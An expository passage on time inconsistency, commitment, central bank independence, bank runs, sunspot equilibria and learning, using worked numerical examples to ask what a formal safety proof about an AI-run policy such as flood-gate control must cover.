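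A better specification would limit the number of homes that actually flood, and the world model would include both this number and the number that insurers record. The guarantee then also depends on the records. Suppose auditors are 95% confident that insurers record at least 80% of flooded homes. If insurers record no more than 100, and that is at least 80% of the total, then no more than 125 homes have flooded. The chance that more than 125 flood is at most

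0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051

so a guarantee of 99.9% about the records becomes one of about 95% about the homes. A stronger proof about the records could hardly improve this, because most of the remaining risk comes from the audit.

Campbell's law is also a reason to doubt the 95% if the auditors did their work before anyone's budget depended on the figure. The auditors would have to keep checking while the AI is in charge, using evidence that neither the AI nor the officials can easily influence, such as aerial photographs.

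Regressional error can occur even if nobody falsifies the records. If engineers compare thousands of policies for the gates and choose the one with the lowest estimated losses, they will tend to choose one whose losses they have underestimated. They can reduce this bias by re-estimating the chosen policy's losses from data they did not use to choose it.

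## Why the best plan for forward-looking people is later abandoned

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how a government can know exactly how people will react and still abandon its own best plan. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best one when the government announces it but stops being the best once people have acted on it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. People who expect the government to abandon the plan don't believe the announcement, and the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change the plan.

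*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to a later action that will no longer look best when the time comes. *Discretion* means choosing whatever looks best at the time. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott showed that officials with discretion can choose the actions a good rule would prescribe but can't make people expect them. Until then, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because officials could always choose the same actions.

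### Houses on a flood plain

In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. If houses are already there, though, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would stay away if they knew the government would never build the levees. But they know it will protect the houses once they and others have built them. So unless a law forbids it, people build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

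Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of families would gain $3 million from living on the flood plain instead of uphill. Floods would cost them $10 million without a levee, and a levee would cost taxpayers $5 million.

| Outcome | Families | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Families build, no levee | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Families build, then a levee | 3 | −5 | −2 |

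The best plan is to announce that there will never be a levee, so that nobody builds a house. But if the houses are there, a levee improves the total from −7 to −2, and a government that cares about the total will build one. The families foresee this and build their houses, so the total is −2 instead of 0.

The residents in the levee effect moved onto the plain because existing defences had kept it dry, whereas these families build before any defences exist because they can predict what the government will do. Records of how people responded to earlier levees would not show this anticipation.

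The problem arises even though the government considers all the future effects of each decision. It also doesn't require a conflict between groups. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even in a society of identical households. If the same people live on the plain and pay for the levee, each family still gains by building there, because its own house hardly changes its tax bill.

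Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a new drug, cancelling the patent would let other firms make it cheaply, but inventors who expected this would do less research. Governments mostly leave patents in place, and Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously propose cancelling them. They were more worried about proposals at the time to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits. Supporters argued correctly that such a tax could not affect past investment, but firms that expected more such taxes would invest less in new sources of oil.

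### Inflation that everyone foresees

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expect, and y the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. As in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, only unexpected inflation raises output:

y = π − πᵉ

The government wants zero inflation and output 2% above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working. Its loss is

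π² + (y − 2)²

If the government can commit to zero inflation, people expect zero, output is normal and the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. But once people have agreed wages on that basis, πᵉ is fixed at zero and the loss becomes π² + (π − 2)². This is lowest at π = 1, where it is 2, so the government would break its promise.

If people understand this, they won't expect zero. For any expected rate, the government's best choice is

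π = (πᵉ + 2)/2

If people expect 1%, it chooses 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, it chooses 1.75%. Its choice matches their expectation only when they expect 2%. Output is then back to normal, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Surprise | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2 |
| No commitment | 2% | 2% | 0% | 8 |
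| Zero inflation that nobody expected | 2% | 0% | −2% | 16 |

The outcome without commitment is a fixed point, so people's forecasts are correct and the government's model is accurate, but this outcome is still twice as bad as the one with commitment. The government can't fix this by simply choosing zero inflation, because that causes a recession if people still expect 2%, as the last row shows.

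### A proof about a plan that nobody follows

Suppose a safety specification requires a loss of no more than 5, and a verifier proves that an AI's plan of zero inflation every year meets it with a loss of 4. The proof assumes the AI will follow the plan. If the AI instead chooses the best action anew each year, it will choose 1% inflation in the first year, and once people understand how it decides, the loss will be 8. The theorem about the plan is still true, but the AI's actual policy is to do whatever looks best at the time. Unless the AI can bind itself to the plan, the verifier has to check that policy instead, using the expectations people would form about it.

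Repeatedly updating the model may not help. Kydland and Prescott simulated officials who estimate how firms respond to an investment tax credit, then choose the rule that would be best if firms kept responding the same way. The new rule changes how firms invest, so the officials estimate again. In one simulation, the economy became more stable over the first two rounds but less stable after the third. The officials settled on a rule that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, by roughly the equivalent of missing every target by 10% on average. In another simulation, the process never settled and the fluctuations grew with each round.

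The procedure settled in most of the simulations, but Kydland and Prescott always found another simple rule that did better. They themselves chose the weights on the officials' goals, so the results show that the procedure can go badly wrong, but not how often it would in practice.

### Adding promises to the state

*Dynamic programming* is the standard way to find the best plan over several periods. It works out the best action for every possible state in the last period, then moves back one period at a time, taking the later choices as given. This works if each new state depends only on the previous state and the action taken. But on the flood plain, the families' decision in the first period also depends on the government's action in the second. Working backwards, we find that the government will build a levee if there are houses, so the families build and the total is −2. We never evaluate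 the plan that gives 0, because we take the government's later choice as given.

The mathematics shows what is missing. Let S be the total value to society, p₂ the government's action in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period. Dynamic programming chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of a small change in p₂, and the second is its effect through what people do in the same period. The best plan also takes account of how p₂ affects people's earlier decision, so it requires

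∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government with discretion has no reason to include the extra term.

We can fix the method of working backwards by adding past promises to the state. The state in the second period then includes both the houses and the government's promise, which it must keep. In the first period, the government compares a total of 0 if it promises no levee, because nobody builds, with −2 if it promises a levee, because families build. It therefore promises no levee, which is the best plan.

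The US Federal Reserve (the Fed), for example, cut its main interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and was unwilling to go lower. Gauti Eggertsson and Michael Woodford had proposed in 2003 that a central bank in this position should commit to keeping rates low even after the economy recovers, because people who expect this will spend more now. In March 2014 the Fed said it might keep rates below normal for some time after employment and inflation were near their goals. Blinder (2019), in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't*, calls this a clear adaptation of Eggertsson and Woodford's idea.

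If a central bank keeps such promises, the right interest rate depends on what it has promised as well as on current conditions. Two economies with the same unemployment and inflation may need different rates if only one of their central banks made a promise during the last slump. In its own statement, the Fed said only what conditions might warrant, which was too cautious to count as a binding promise.

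Adding a promise to the model's state makes the calculation correct, but it doesn't force the government to keep the promise. If some families built anyway, keeping it would mean leaving them unprotected and accepting −7, when the government could get −2 by protecting them.

### Delayed rules and reputation

Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. By then, most people would have agreed on wages and prices with the new rule in mind, so the change could not take them by surprise. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone would notice a breach. But they would allow faster changes in an emergency, and a flood that threatens a thousand homes would qualify.

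*A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets* (Clayton and Schaab, 2022) proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which the central bank may change its own inflation target, but only one period in advance. In the numerical example, a bank setting next year's target knows that people will expect whatever it announces. A higher target would raise inflation without raising output, so the bank chooses zero. In Clayton and Schaab's model, the bank also knows more than the government about lasting changes in the economy, and the arrangement does as well as full commitment would if everyone had that knowledge. The bank still needs an incentive to meet the target when the year arrives.

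The fear of losing people's trust could provide one. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government has always delivered it, but expect 2% for ever after a single surprise. A surprise lowers this year's loss by 2 and raises the loss in every later year by 4. If the government gives each year's loss δ times the weight of the previous year's, it will keep its promise when

2 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ)

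which means that δ is at least one-third. If people forgive a surprise after one year, δ has to be at least one-half. A government that expects to lose the next election may care too little about later years to meet either condition.

Reputation also depends on how easily the public can observe a policy, as Stokey points out. Inflation is easy to observe because figures come out every month. According to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, countries that produce about two-thirds of the world's output now use inflation targets, and their central banks regularly report on progress, which gives them more to lose by breaking the promise. A government has more trouble earning a reputation for refusing to build levees, because it may have to prove it only once in a generation, by letting people's homes flood.

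### Independent central banks

A government can also hand over monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than it does. Suppose that a shock raises or lowers output by 2 percentage points, with equal chances, after people have formed their expectations but before anyone sets inflation. A bank that gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does would still respond to the shock, but would be less tempted to create surprises. The average results, judged by the government's own loss, are:

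| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 2% | 10 |
| Bank that always delivers zero | 0% | 8 |
| Bank that gives inflation four times the weight | 0.5% | 7 |
| Government committed to a rule that responds to shocks | 0% | 6 |

The strictest bank isn't the best one here, because it does nothing to soften a recession.

In an influential 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries using data for 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Independence had no clear relationship with economic growth or unemployment. These results fit the theory that commitment lowers inflation without changing average output.

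But a public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence predicts outcomes poorly, and that price stability depends on less tangible things, such as the priority a society gives it. In the United States, for example, average inflation fell from 7.2% a year in 1975–85 to 2.5% in 1995–2000, although the Fed's legal independence hardly changed. Comparing countries before and after they reformed their central banks is also difficult, because so many reformed them at about the same time. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) calls the change an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution".

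In May 1997, Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The long-run inflation rate implied by British bond prices soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. The public's dislike of inflation can't have changed much in that time, so the announcement itself probably lowered expected inflation. But it may also have reassured investors about Labour's economic policy in general.

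Germany is harder to explain. Debelle and Fischer point out that the German central bank, which supposedly had enormous credibility, presided over two big recessions after 1980 to keep inflation low. If people trust a central bank, they should expect lower inflation as soon as the bank promises it, and the bank should not need a recession to bring inflation down.

### Whether central banks gave in to the temptation

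Bennett McCallum doubted that central banks behave as the theory predicts. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that a bank can avoid the inflationary bias without a formal commitment. How strongly it responds to shocks doesn't determine its average inflation rate, so it can respond fully and still average zero inflation, like the committed government in the table. Every year it would have to resist the temptation to create surprise inflation, but its officials may understand that giving in would eventually make things worse.

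He also criticised contracts that penalise the central bank for inflation. The government has to enforce the contract and faces the same temptation as the bank, so the contract only moves the problem to the government. This seems logically right, but moving the problem can still help. If changing the contract requires a new law that takes a year to pass, the government can no longer create surprise inflation quickly.

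Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, bases his doubts on events soon after Kydland and Prescott's paper. Paul Volcker at the Fed and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain brought inflation down, though this caused great hardship, and Blinder thinks they had probably never heard of time inconsistency. He credits tough discretionary decisions, not the rules or other commitment devices that academics discussed.

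Blinder's own account of Volcker is less clear-cut. Volcker wrote that targeting the money supply had imposed discipline on the Fed and left it "lashed to the mast", and Blinder calls this an unusual commitment device. But the Fed had adopted it voluntarily, and dropped it in 1982 without losing its reputation for fighting inflation. President Carter had also appointed Volcker because he wanted a determined inflation fighter, which resembles handing policy to someone who dislikes inflation more. Thatcher's case supports Blinder better, because elected politicians, not an independent Bank of England, made the decisions.

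The theory also assumes that policymakers want output above its normal level. Blinder says the Fed interprets its employment goal as bringing unemployment down to its "natural" rate, which corresponds to normal output. If we replace (y − 2)² with y² in the loss, the best choice becomes π = πᵉ/2. The only fixed point is then zero inflation, so no commitment is needed. A central bank with this goal might still produce high inflation by mistake, for example by underestimating the natural rate of unemployment.

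*The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) offers another explanation of inflationary bias. When a central bank loosens policy, output and employment begin to rise within two or three months, but inflation responds only after one or two years. An impatient politician will therefore prefer looser policy, whether or not people foresee the inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, even a perfectly patient government has the bias if people expect it to choose afresh each year. Protecting the central bank from elections could help under either theory, so low inflation in countries with independent central banks doesn't show which theory is right.

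## Several equilibria, sunspots and learning

In the inflation example, only one expected rate would come true if the government could not commit to a policy, so anyone who knew the model could predict the result. In other models, several expectations would each come true if everyone held them. Such a model can describe people's aims, resources and expectations correctly and still not predict what they will do.

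### A sound bank that can fail

Merton's bank collapsed because its depositors believed a rumour. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models such a bank mathematically, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model using small numbers.

A hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that pay $2 for each dollar after two years, but return only the original dollar if the bank ends them after one. After a year, 25 depositors will need their money at once, while the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance who will be in which group, and the bank can't tell them apart.

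The bank offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and $1.813 to anyone who waits for two. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank pays them $32 in total and keeps $68 in the projects. The $68 grows to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors $1.813 each. People who dislike risk prefer this to owning the projects themselves, because they lose less if they need the money early.

If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, those who wait get

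2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Share who withdraw early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 |
| 40% | $1.63 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 |
| 70% | $0.69 |
| 79% or more | nothing |

A depositor who can wait is better off waiting if they expect fewer than 56.25% to withdraw, and withdrawing immediately if they expect more. A forecast that 25% will withdraw and a forecast of a run each come true if everyone believes them, so both are fixed points of the depositors' response function. The response jumps up at the cut-off, which leaves a fixed point on each side, whereas in the village example it jumped down, so no forecast of attendance was correct.

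The bank's projects are equally good whether or not there is a run. A mild doubt about the bank is not enough to start one. Diamond notes that a patient depositor who expects 27% of depositors to withdraw will still wait. A run needs something that changes nearly everyone's forecast at once, so depositors must see it and believe that others see it too. A newspaper story can have this effect even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it.

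A bank could prevent runs by paying only $1 to people who withdraw early, but then its customers would do just as well without it. It could instead announce that it will pay no more than 25 people in the first year. Anyone who waits then gets $1.813 however long the queue is, so nobody who can wait joins it, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money early. If 30 do, five of them can't withdraw that year.

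Deposit insurance avoids that problem, because a government can raise taxes to pay depositors what the bank promised them. In the simplest version of the model, depositors who trust the government's promise don't run, so it never has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig contrast this with emergency loans that a central bank can grant or refuse. If depositors doubt that officials will lend, that doubt can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig also expect insurance to need regulation alongside it, because bank managers can take risks that outsiders don't see.

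### Sunspots

People would not put money in a bank if they were certain of a run, but they will deposit at least some of their money if a run is unlikely enough. The timing of a run could depend on anything that everybody observes. Diamond and Dybvig's examples include a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a negative government forecast and "even sunspots".

In economics, a *sunspot* is an event that has no direct economic effect but changes outcomes because people expect it to. In *Sunspot Equilibrium* (2007), Karl Shell explains the name as a joke about the Victorian economist Jevons, who seriously tried to link business cycles to spots on the sun. Shell and David Cass had asked in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983) whether such events could affect an economy in which everyone has rational expectations.

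They proved that sunspots can't matter if people agree on the odds and the economy is finite and perfectly competitive, with a market for every kind of insurance and some standard conditions on tastes and production. Take two farmers who share a harvest that is the same size whether or not a sunspot appears. If both think the chance of a sunspot is 50%, and both dislike risk, neither has any reason to bet on it. If one thinks the chance is 70% and the other thinks it is 30%, they will bet, and how much each eats will depend on whether a sunspot appears.

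Sunspots can also matter when some insurance is missing. For example, nobody can insure against an event that happened before they were born. In 1981, the economist Costas Azariadis showed that an economy with overlapping young and old generations can fluctuate with a sunspot forever. His result depends on people offering more work when work pays less.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who expect a lean year work harder now to prepare for it, and people who expect a good year relax. For each 1% by which they expect next year's output to be below normal, this year's output is 2% above normal, and for each 1% they expect it to be above normal, this year's is 2% below, up to a limit of 3% either way. If everyone always expects normal output, output is always normal.

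Now suppose an almanac labels each year "bright" or "dark", and the label changes from one year to the next nine times out of ten. People expect output to be 3% above normal in bright years and 3% below in dark ones. In a bright year, their average expectation for the next year is therefore

0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −2.4%

They work harder, and output rises to its limit of 3% above normal. In a dark year the opposite happens. Everyone's expectations are right, even though the almanac doesn't affect what anyone can produce.

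Shell stresses that a sunspot equilibrium is usually more than a random choice among the equilibria that would exist without sunspots. In this example, if people could foresee everything and ignored the almanac, a year with output 3% below normal would have to be followed by one at least 1.5% above normal. With the almanac, one dark year in ten is followed by another, with output 3% below normal in both. An economist who worked out every equilibrium without sunspots could therefore wrongly conclude that two bad years never come in a row.

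### Which equilibria people can learn

Some economists narrow the list of equilibria by asking which of them people could reach through experience. Let the price of wheat be

p = μ + α × expected p

Farmers who expect a higher price sow more, which lowers the price, so α is negative. *Adaptive Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives α from how supply and demand respond to price. If a $1 rise in the expected price raises supply by 3 tonnes, and a $1 rise in the actual price lowers demand by 2 tonnes, α is −3/2. In a model of money like the one Lucas used, α is between 0 and 1.

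With μ = 10 and α = −1.5, the equilibrium price is 4, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. Suppose the price was 5 last year. The table shows what happens if farmers expect last year's price to continue, and what happens if they expect the average of all prices so far.

| Year | Price if farmers expect last year's price | Price if farmers expect the average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
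| 2 | 6.25 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 9.06 | 4.02 |

To see why the results differ so much, let e be the forecast and p* the equilibrium price. Then

p − e = (1 − α)(p* − e)

With α = −1.5, the price lies in the same direction from the forecast as the equilibrium, but 2.5 times as far away. Farmers who adopt the latest price as their new forecast overshoot and end up 1.5 times as far from the equilibrium as before. They get closer if they move only a small part of the way to the latest price. Farmers who forecast with an average over n years move only 1/n of the way, so their steps soon become small enough. If farmers correct the same fraction of their error each year, they keep getting closer as long as that fraction is below 0.8.

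If α is greater than 1, the price and the equilibrium are on opposite sides of the forecast, so even small steps toward the price move the forecast away from the equilibrium. Learning in small steps therefore converges to the equilibrium only if α < 1.

*E-stability*, short for expectational stability, turns this into a general test. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* distinguishes the perceived law of motion, which is how people think the economy works, from the actual law of motion that results when they act on that belief. In the wheat market, farmers who believe that the average price is e produce an average price of T(e) = μ + αe. The equilibrium is E-stable if the process

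de/dτ = T(e) − e

returns to it after a small disturbance, where τ is an imaginary time in which beliefs adjust smoothly. The right-hand side equals −(1 − α)(e − p*), so the process returns if α is below 1. Evans and Honkapohja connected this condition with what happens when people re-estimate their forecasts from data, as an econometrician would.

This condition is weaker than the one for retraining in performative prediction, where the steepness of the response had to be below 1 in either direction. An institution that retrains only on its latest data is like the farmers who expect last year's price. Averaging past data damps the overshooting, however negative α is. The traffic service whose forecasts alternated between 40% and 60% could have got the forecast right by publishing the average of the two.

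E-stability can show that people won't learn an equilibrium even if it is the only one. With μ = −2 and α = 1.5, the equilibrium price is again 4, but a forecast of 5 produces a price of 5.5. If people raise their forecast in response, the price rises further.

The equilibria in which 25% and 100% of the bank's depositors withdraw are both E-stable, because depositors who expect slightly more than 25% or slightly fewer than 100% to withdraw still act the same way. The E-stability test rules out only a third equilibrium, in which exactly 56.25% withdraw and patient depositors are indifferent between withdrawing and waiting. Depositors' initial beliefs determine which of the two stable equilibria they reach.

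The answer also depends on how people learn. They might try to reason their way to the equilibrium before the first harvest, which economists call eductive learning. If α were −0.5, farmers who knew that the price must be between 0 and 10 could work out that it will be between 5 and 10, then between 5 and 7.5, and so on until they reached 6.67. With α = −1.5, they could conclude only that the price will be between −5 and 10. As Duffy notes, an equilibrium that people can learn in one way may not be learnable in the other, so experimenters can use such cases to find out how people learn.

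### Learning to follow a sunspot

Michael Woodford showed in 1990 that people who learn from experience can come to follow sunspots, even if they begin with almost no belief in them. In the almanac example, suppose people initially think that output is 0.1% above normal in bright years and 0.1% below in dark ones. In a bright year, they expect output to be 0.08% below normal next year, so they work a little harder and output is 0.16% above normal. The almanac now seems to matter more than they thought, so they revise their beliefs, and the difference between bright and dark years grows until output reaches its limits of 3% above normal in bright years and 3% below in dark ones.

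This depends on the almanac's pattern. If the label changed only half the time, people could learn nothing about the next year from a bright one, output would be normal, and they would stop believing the almanac. The belief grows only if the label changes more than three-quarters of the time.

A government can sometimes choose a policy that leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose lenders demand an interest rate equal to a fixed real return plus the inflation they expect next year. The central bank sets the rate at that same real return plus φ times current inflation. Both can hold only if

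φ × current inflation = expected inflation next year

If φ is 0.5 and a sunspot raises inflation to 4%, people can expect 2% next year and 1% the year after, and be right. The same is true of any other starting figure, so sunspots can affect inflation. If φ is 1.5, inflation of 4% requires people to expect 6% next year, then 9%, and so on without limit. If economists can rule out such explosive paths, zero inflation is the only equilibrium left. This is one argument for central banks to raise interest rates by more than inflation rises.

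The argument depends on the rest of the model. In the formula above, a fixed interest rate (φ = 0) determines only the inflation people expect next year, so current inflation can jump with a sunspot. But Shell reports that in a 1988 model by Woodford, a fixed interest rate gave a unique equilibrium, while a fixed growth rate of money allowed sunspots to affect the economy. Removing sunspots can also do more harm than good. Shell describes a model in which the government can remove them by holding prices to a target path, but this makes the economy substantially less efficient. Similarly, he and James Peck found that if a run is unlikely enough, the best contract for a bank's depositors leaves some risk of one.

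### Sunspots and price forecasts in the laboratory

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported what they called the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. They gave traders a signal with no bearing on the value of the goods, both in a call market, where traders couldn't see one another's bids and offers before trading, and in a double auction, where they could watch them as trading went on. The signal always affected the outcome in the call market, but only occasionally in the double auction. It also had an effect only if the traders had a common understanding of what it meant. One likely reason the markets differed is that bids and offers, when traders can see them, are a better guide to what others will do than an irrelevant signal.

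An earlier experiment by Ramon Marimon and colleagues (1993) suggests that people can acquire such an understanding through experience. Participants in a small economy of overlapping generations saw a coloured square blinking on their screens. The square alone did not produce cycles in prices. In the training rounds, the researchers also changed the size of each generation when the colour changed, but participants could not see this. When the researchers then kept the size fixed and left the square on the screen, the trained participants produced cycles in prices.

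Other experiments test whether people find an equilibrium when there is only one. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe 78 participants in 13 markets of six people each. The participants' only task was to predict the price, and the researchers paid them according to their accuracy. In some of the markets a higher average forecast lowered the price, as with wheat, and in the others it raised the price, as with shares. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, gives the formulas:

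negative feedback: p = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

positive feedback: p = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast) + noise

Apart from the noise, the equilibrium price is 60 in both markets. The slopes are about −0.95 and 0.95, so both equilibria are E-stable and pass the stricter test for retraining. However, in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) report that prices converged quickly only under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, prices tended to fluctuate widely and stay away from 60.

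The formulas suggest why. If everyone forecasts 70 under negative feedback, the price is about 50.5, and a mistake of nearly 20 points is easy to notice. Under positive feedback, the price is about 69.5, so participants earn almost the full reward for a forecast 10 points from the equilibrium of 60. If they forecast the average of all past prices, they would need more than two million rounds to halve that distance. They also earn a high reward by following a trend. If the price has risen from 60 to 62 and everyone forecasts 64, the price will be 63.8.

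Evans, Hommes and colleagues' *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* studied how the strength of the feedback affects an asset market. In their theory, forecasts that look further ahead have less effect on today's price, which should make the price less volatile. Their laboratory markets with short horizons behaved as the theory predicted. These markets had few participants and modest rewards, so they can't show how much prices would swing among professional investors. But they do show that people may not reach an equilibrium within any useful time, even if it passes the E-stability test.

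### The European Central Bank's promise in 2012

In July 2012, Spain had to pay more than 7% a year to borrow for ten years, and many investors feared it would default or leave the euro. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September, the ECB promised to buy shorter-term government bonds of euro countries that accepted certain conditions, and set no limit in advance on the amount. The ECB never bought any bonds under this programme, but by the end of the year Spain's ten-year borrowing cost had fallen to just over 5%.

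The promise may have worked like deposit insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government owes a year's national income and can spend at most 5% of national income on interest. If investors trust it, they lend at 3%, which it can pay, but if they expect a default, they demand 7%, which it can't. A buyer known to be ready to lend at 3% removes the default equilibrium without having to lend anything.

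Economists disagree about whether this is what happened. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argued in 2013 that fear had pushed borrowing costs far above what the countries' finances justified. They pointed out that borrowing costs fell most where they had been highest, although government debts kept rising relative to national income. Germany's central bank thought high borrowing costs had largely reflected real weaknesses, and objected that the ECB was taking over risks that investors should bear.

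The rise in debts is good evidence that better public finances did not cause the fall in borrowing costs. But investors may have expected the ECB to cover part of their losses, which would have lowered borrowing costs even if there had only ever been one equilibrium. In that case too, costs would probably have fallen most for the riskiest countries. The ECB never bought any bonds, but that doesn't settle the question, because a guarantee can be valuable even if nobody claims on it. To tell the two explanations apart, economists would have to know how likely investors thought a default was and how much they expected the ECB to pay if it happened, but bond prices combine the two.

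### What a proof has to cover

If a policy is consistent with several equilibria, a proof that covers only one of them can't guarantee the outcome. A flood plain might stay empty because shops and families each wait for the other to move in, or it might fill up with both. An AI that runs the flood gates the same way in either case could keep losses below the agreed limit only if the plain stays empty.

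Diamond and Dybvig distinguished bank contracts that have the best outcome as one of several equilibria from those that have it as their only equilibrium. For example, a specification might require that no more than 40% of depositors withdraw in the first year. The ordinary contract meets it in one equilibrium and violates it in the other. If the bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals, patient depositors do best by waiting, whatever the others do. The specification then holds even if depositors expect each other to behave irrationally, so proving it requires no theory of what they expect from one another. The proof still assumes that the bank keeps its word and that the number of people who need their money early is known.

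If no acceptable policy removes the bad equilibrium, the world model has to include how people end up in one equilibrium or another. A modeller could assume, for instance, that a run starts with a probability of 2% a year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one run is then

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The 2% would have to be estimated from past panics, and people may panic more or less often under a new policy, or after reading a certificate that the bank is safe. The Lucas critique therefore also applies to the rule that selects the equilibrium.

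A verifier also can't check only the equilibria that people could learn. The bank run is one of them, and the positive-feedback markets spent long periods away from an equilibrium that passed the test. The verifier would also have to check what happens before people reach an equilibrium, which requires a larger model. QuantEcon notes, in its account of Margaret Bray's early model of learning, that the state of such a system has to include measures of what people believe. For example, two wheat markets with the same price today can have different prices next year if the farmers in one of them remember a longer run of harvests.

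## Soros's reflexivity and financial models that change markets

In the laboratory markets with positive feedback, prices stayed away from equilibrium for long periods. The investor George Soros believes that real financial markets often do the same. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), he calls equilibrium an extreme case that markets are unlikely to reach. He formed his ideas as a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Soros later used his ideas to run a hedge fund.

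### Thinking that changes its own subject

Soros begins with fallibility, his term for the idea that people never fully understand a situation they are part of. They can know individual facts, but their overall view is biased, inconsistent or both. People act on these flawed views and so change the situation, which Soros calls reflexivity.

Soros says thinking has a *cognitive function*, to understand the world, and a *manipulative function*, to change it to one's advantage. If people only observed, the facts would settle whether they were right, as they do for "It is raining". In *General Theory of Reflexivity*, Soros (2009) contrasts this with "This is a revolutionary moment", which may become true if enough people act on it. The facts then no longer test the belief independently, because the belief helped to produce them.

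Soros concludes that the outcome is indeterminate, but this doesn't follow from the circularity alone. In the election example, the forecast and the result each depended on the other, yet 50% was the only correct forecast. The outcome is indeterminate only if people can interpret the same facts differently and can change their interpretation in ways that nobody can list in advance. Soros seems to accept this, since he names fallibility as the main source of uncertainty in human affairs. He means uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense, where nobody knows the probabilities, as opposed to risk, where they are known.

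### The conglomerate boom of the 1960s

In Soros's theory, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In *Financial Markets*, Soros (2009) returns to an example he first used in 1987, the American conglomerates of the late 1960s, which grew by buying other companies. The trend was their rising earnings per share. Investors treated this as a reason to pay more for the shares, but the high share price had helped cause the rise in earnings per share.

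Suppose a conglomerate earns $1 million a year and has a million shares. Investors expect growth, so they pay $30 a share, or 30 times earnings. The conglomerate buys a slow-growing firm that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million, and pays with about 333,000 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.33 million shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although neither business earns more than before. If investors still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45.

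To keep growing at this rate, the company has to double its earnings through acquisitions every year. In the tenth year, it would need to buy firms that earn $512 million. If investors lose faith after the first purchase and pay only 10 times earnings, the shares fall to $15, and buying similar firms no longer raises earnings per share. The dull firm's former owners have then exchanged a $10 million business for shares worth $5 million.

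Soros divides a boom and bust into stages. At first, earnings improve without investors noticing. Once they notice, their expectations push the trend further. A setback may test the trend, and if it survives, investors grow more confident until their expectations are far ahead of reality. In a "twilight" period, people keep buying although they no longer believe in the boom. Finally the trend reverses. The crash is faster than the boom because people who bought with borrowed money have to sell.

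Soros says the conglomerate boom turned when Leasco, a computer-leasing company, failed to take over a large New York bank. (He names Manufacturers Hanover, but Leasco's target in 1969 was Chemical Bank.) Stock prices then fell, problems that growth had hidden came to light, and earnings collapsed. The president of Ogden, another conglomerate, told Soros that he had "no audience to play to".

Soros admits that his model can't predict whether a boom will survive a given test. He thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 would end what he calls a "super-bubble", the long expansion of credit that began in the 1980s, but the bubble continued for another decade. This makes his boom-bust sequence hard to refute, because it allows for a boom to either pass or fail any test. The claim that overpriced shares or houses change the earnings or credit behind them is easier to check against company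 accounts and lending records.

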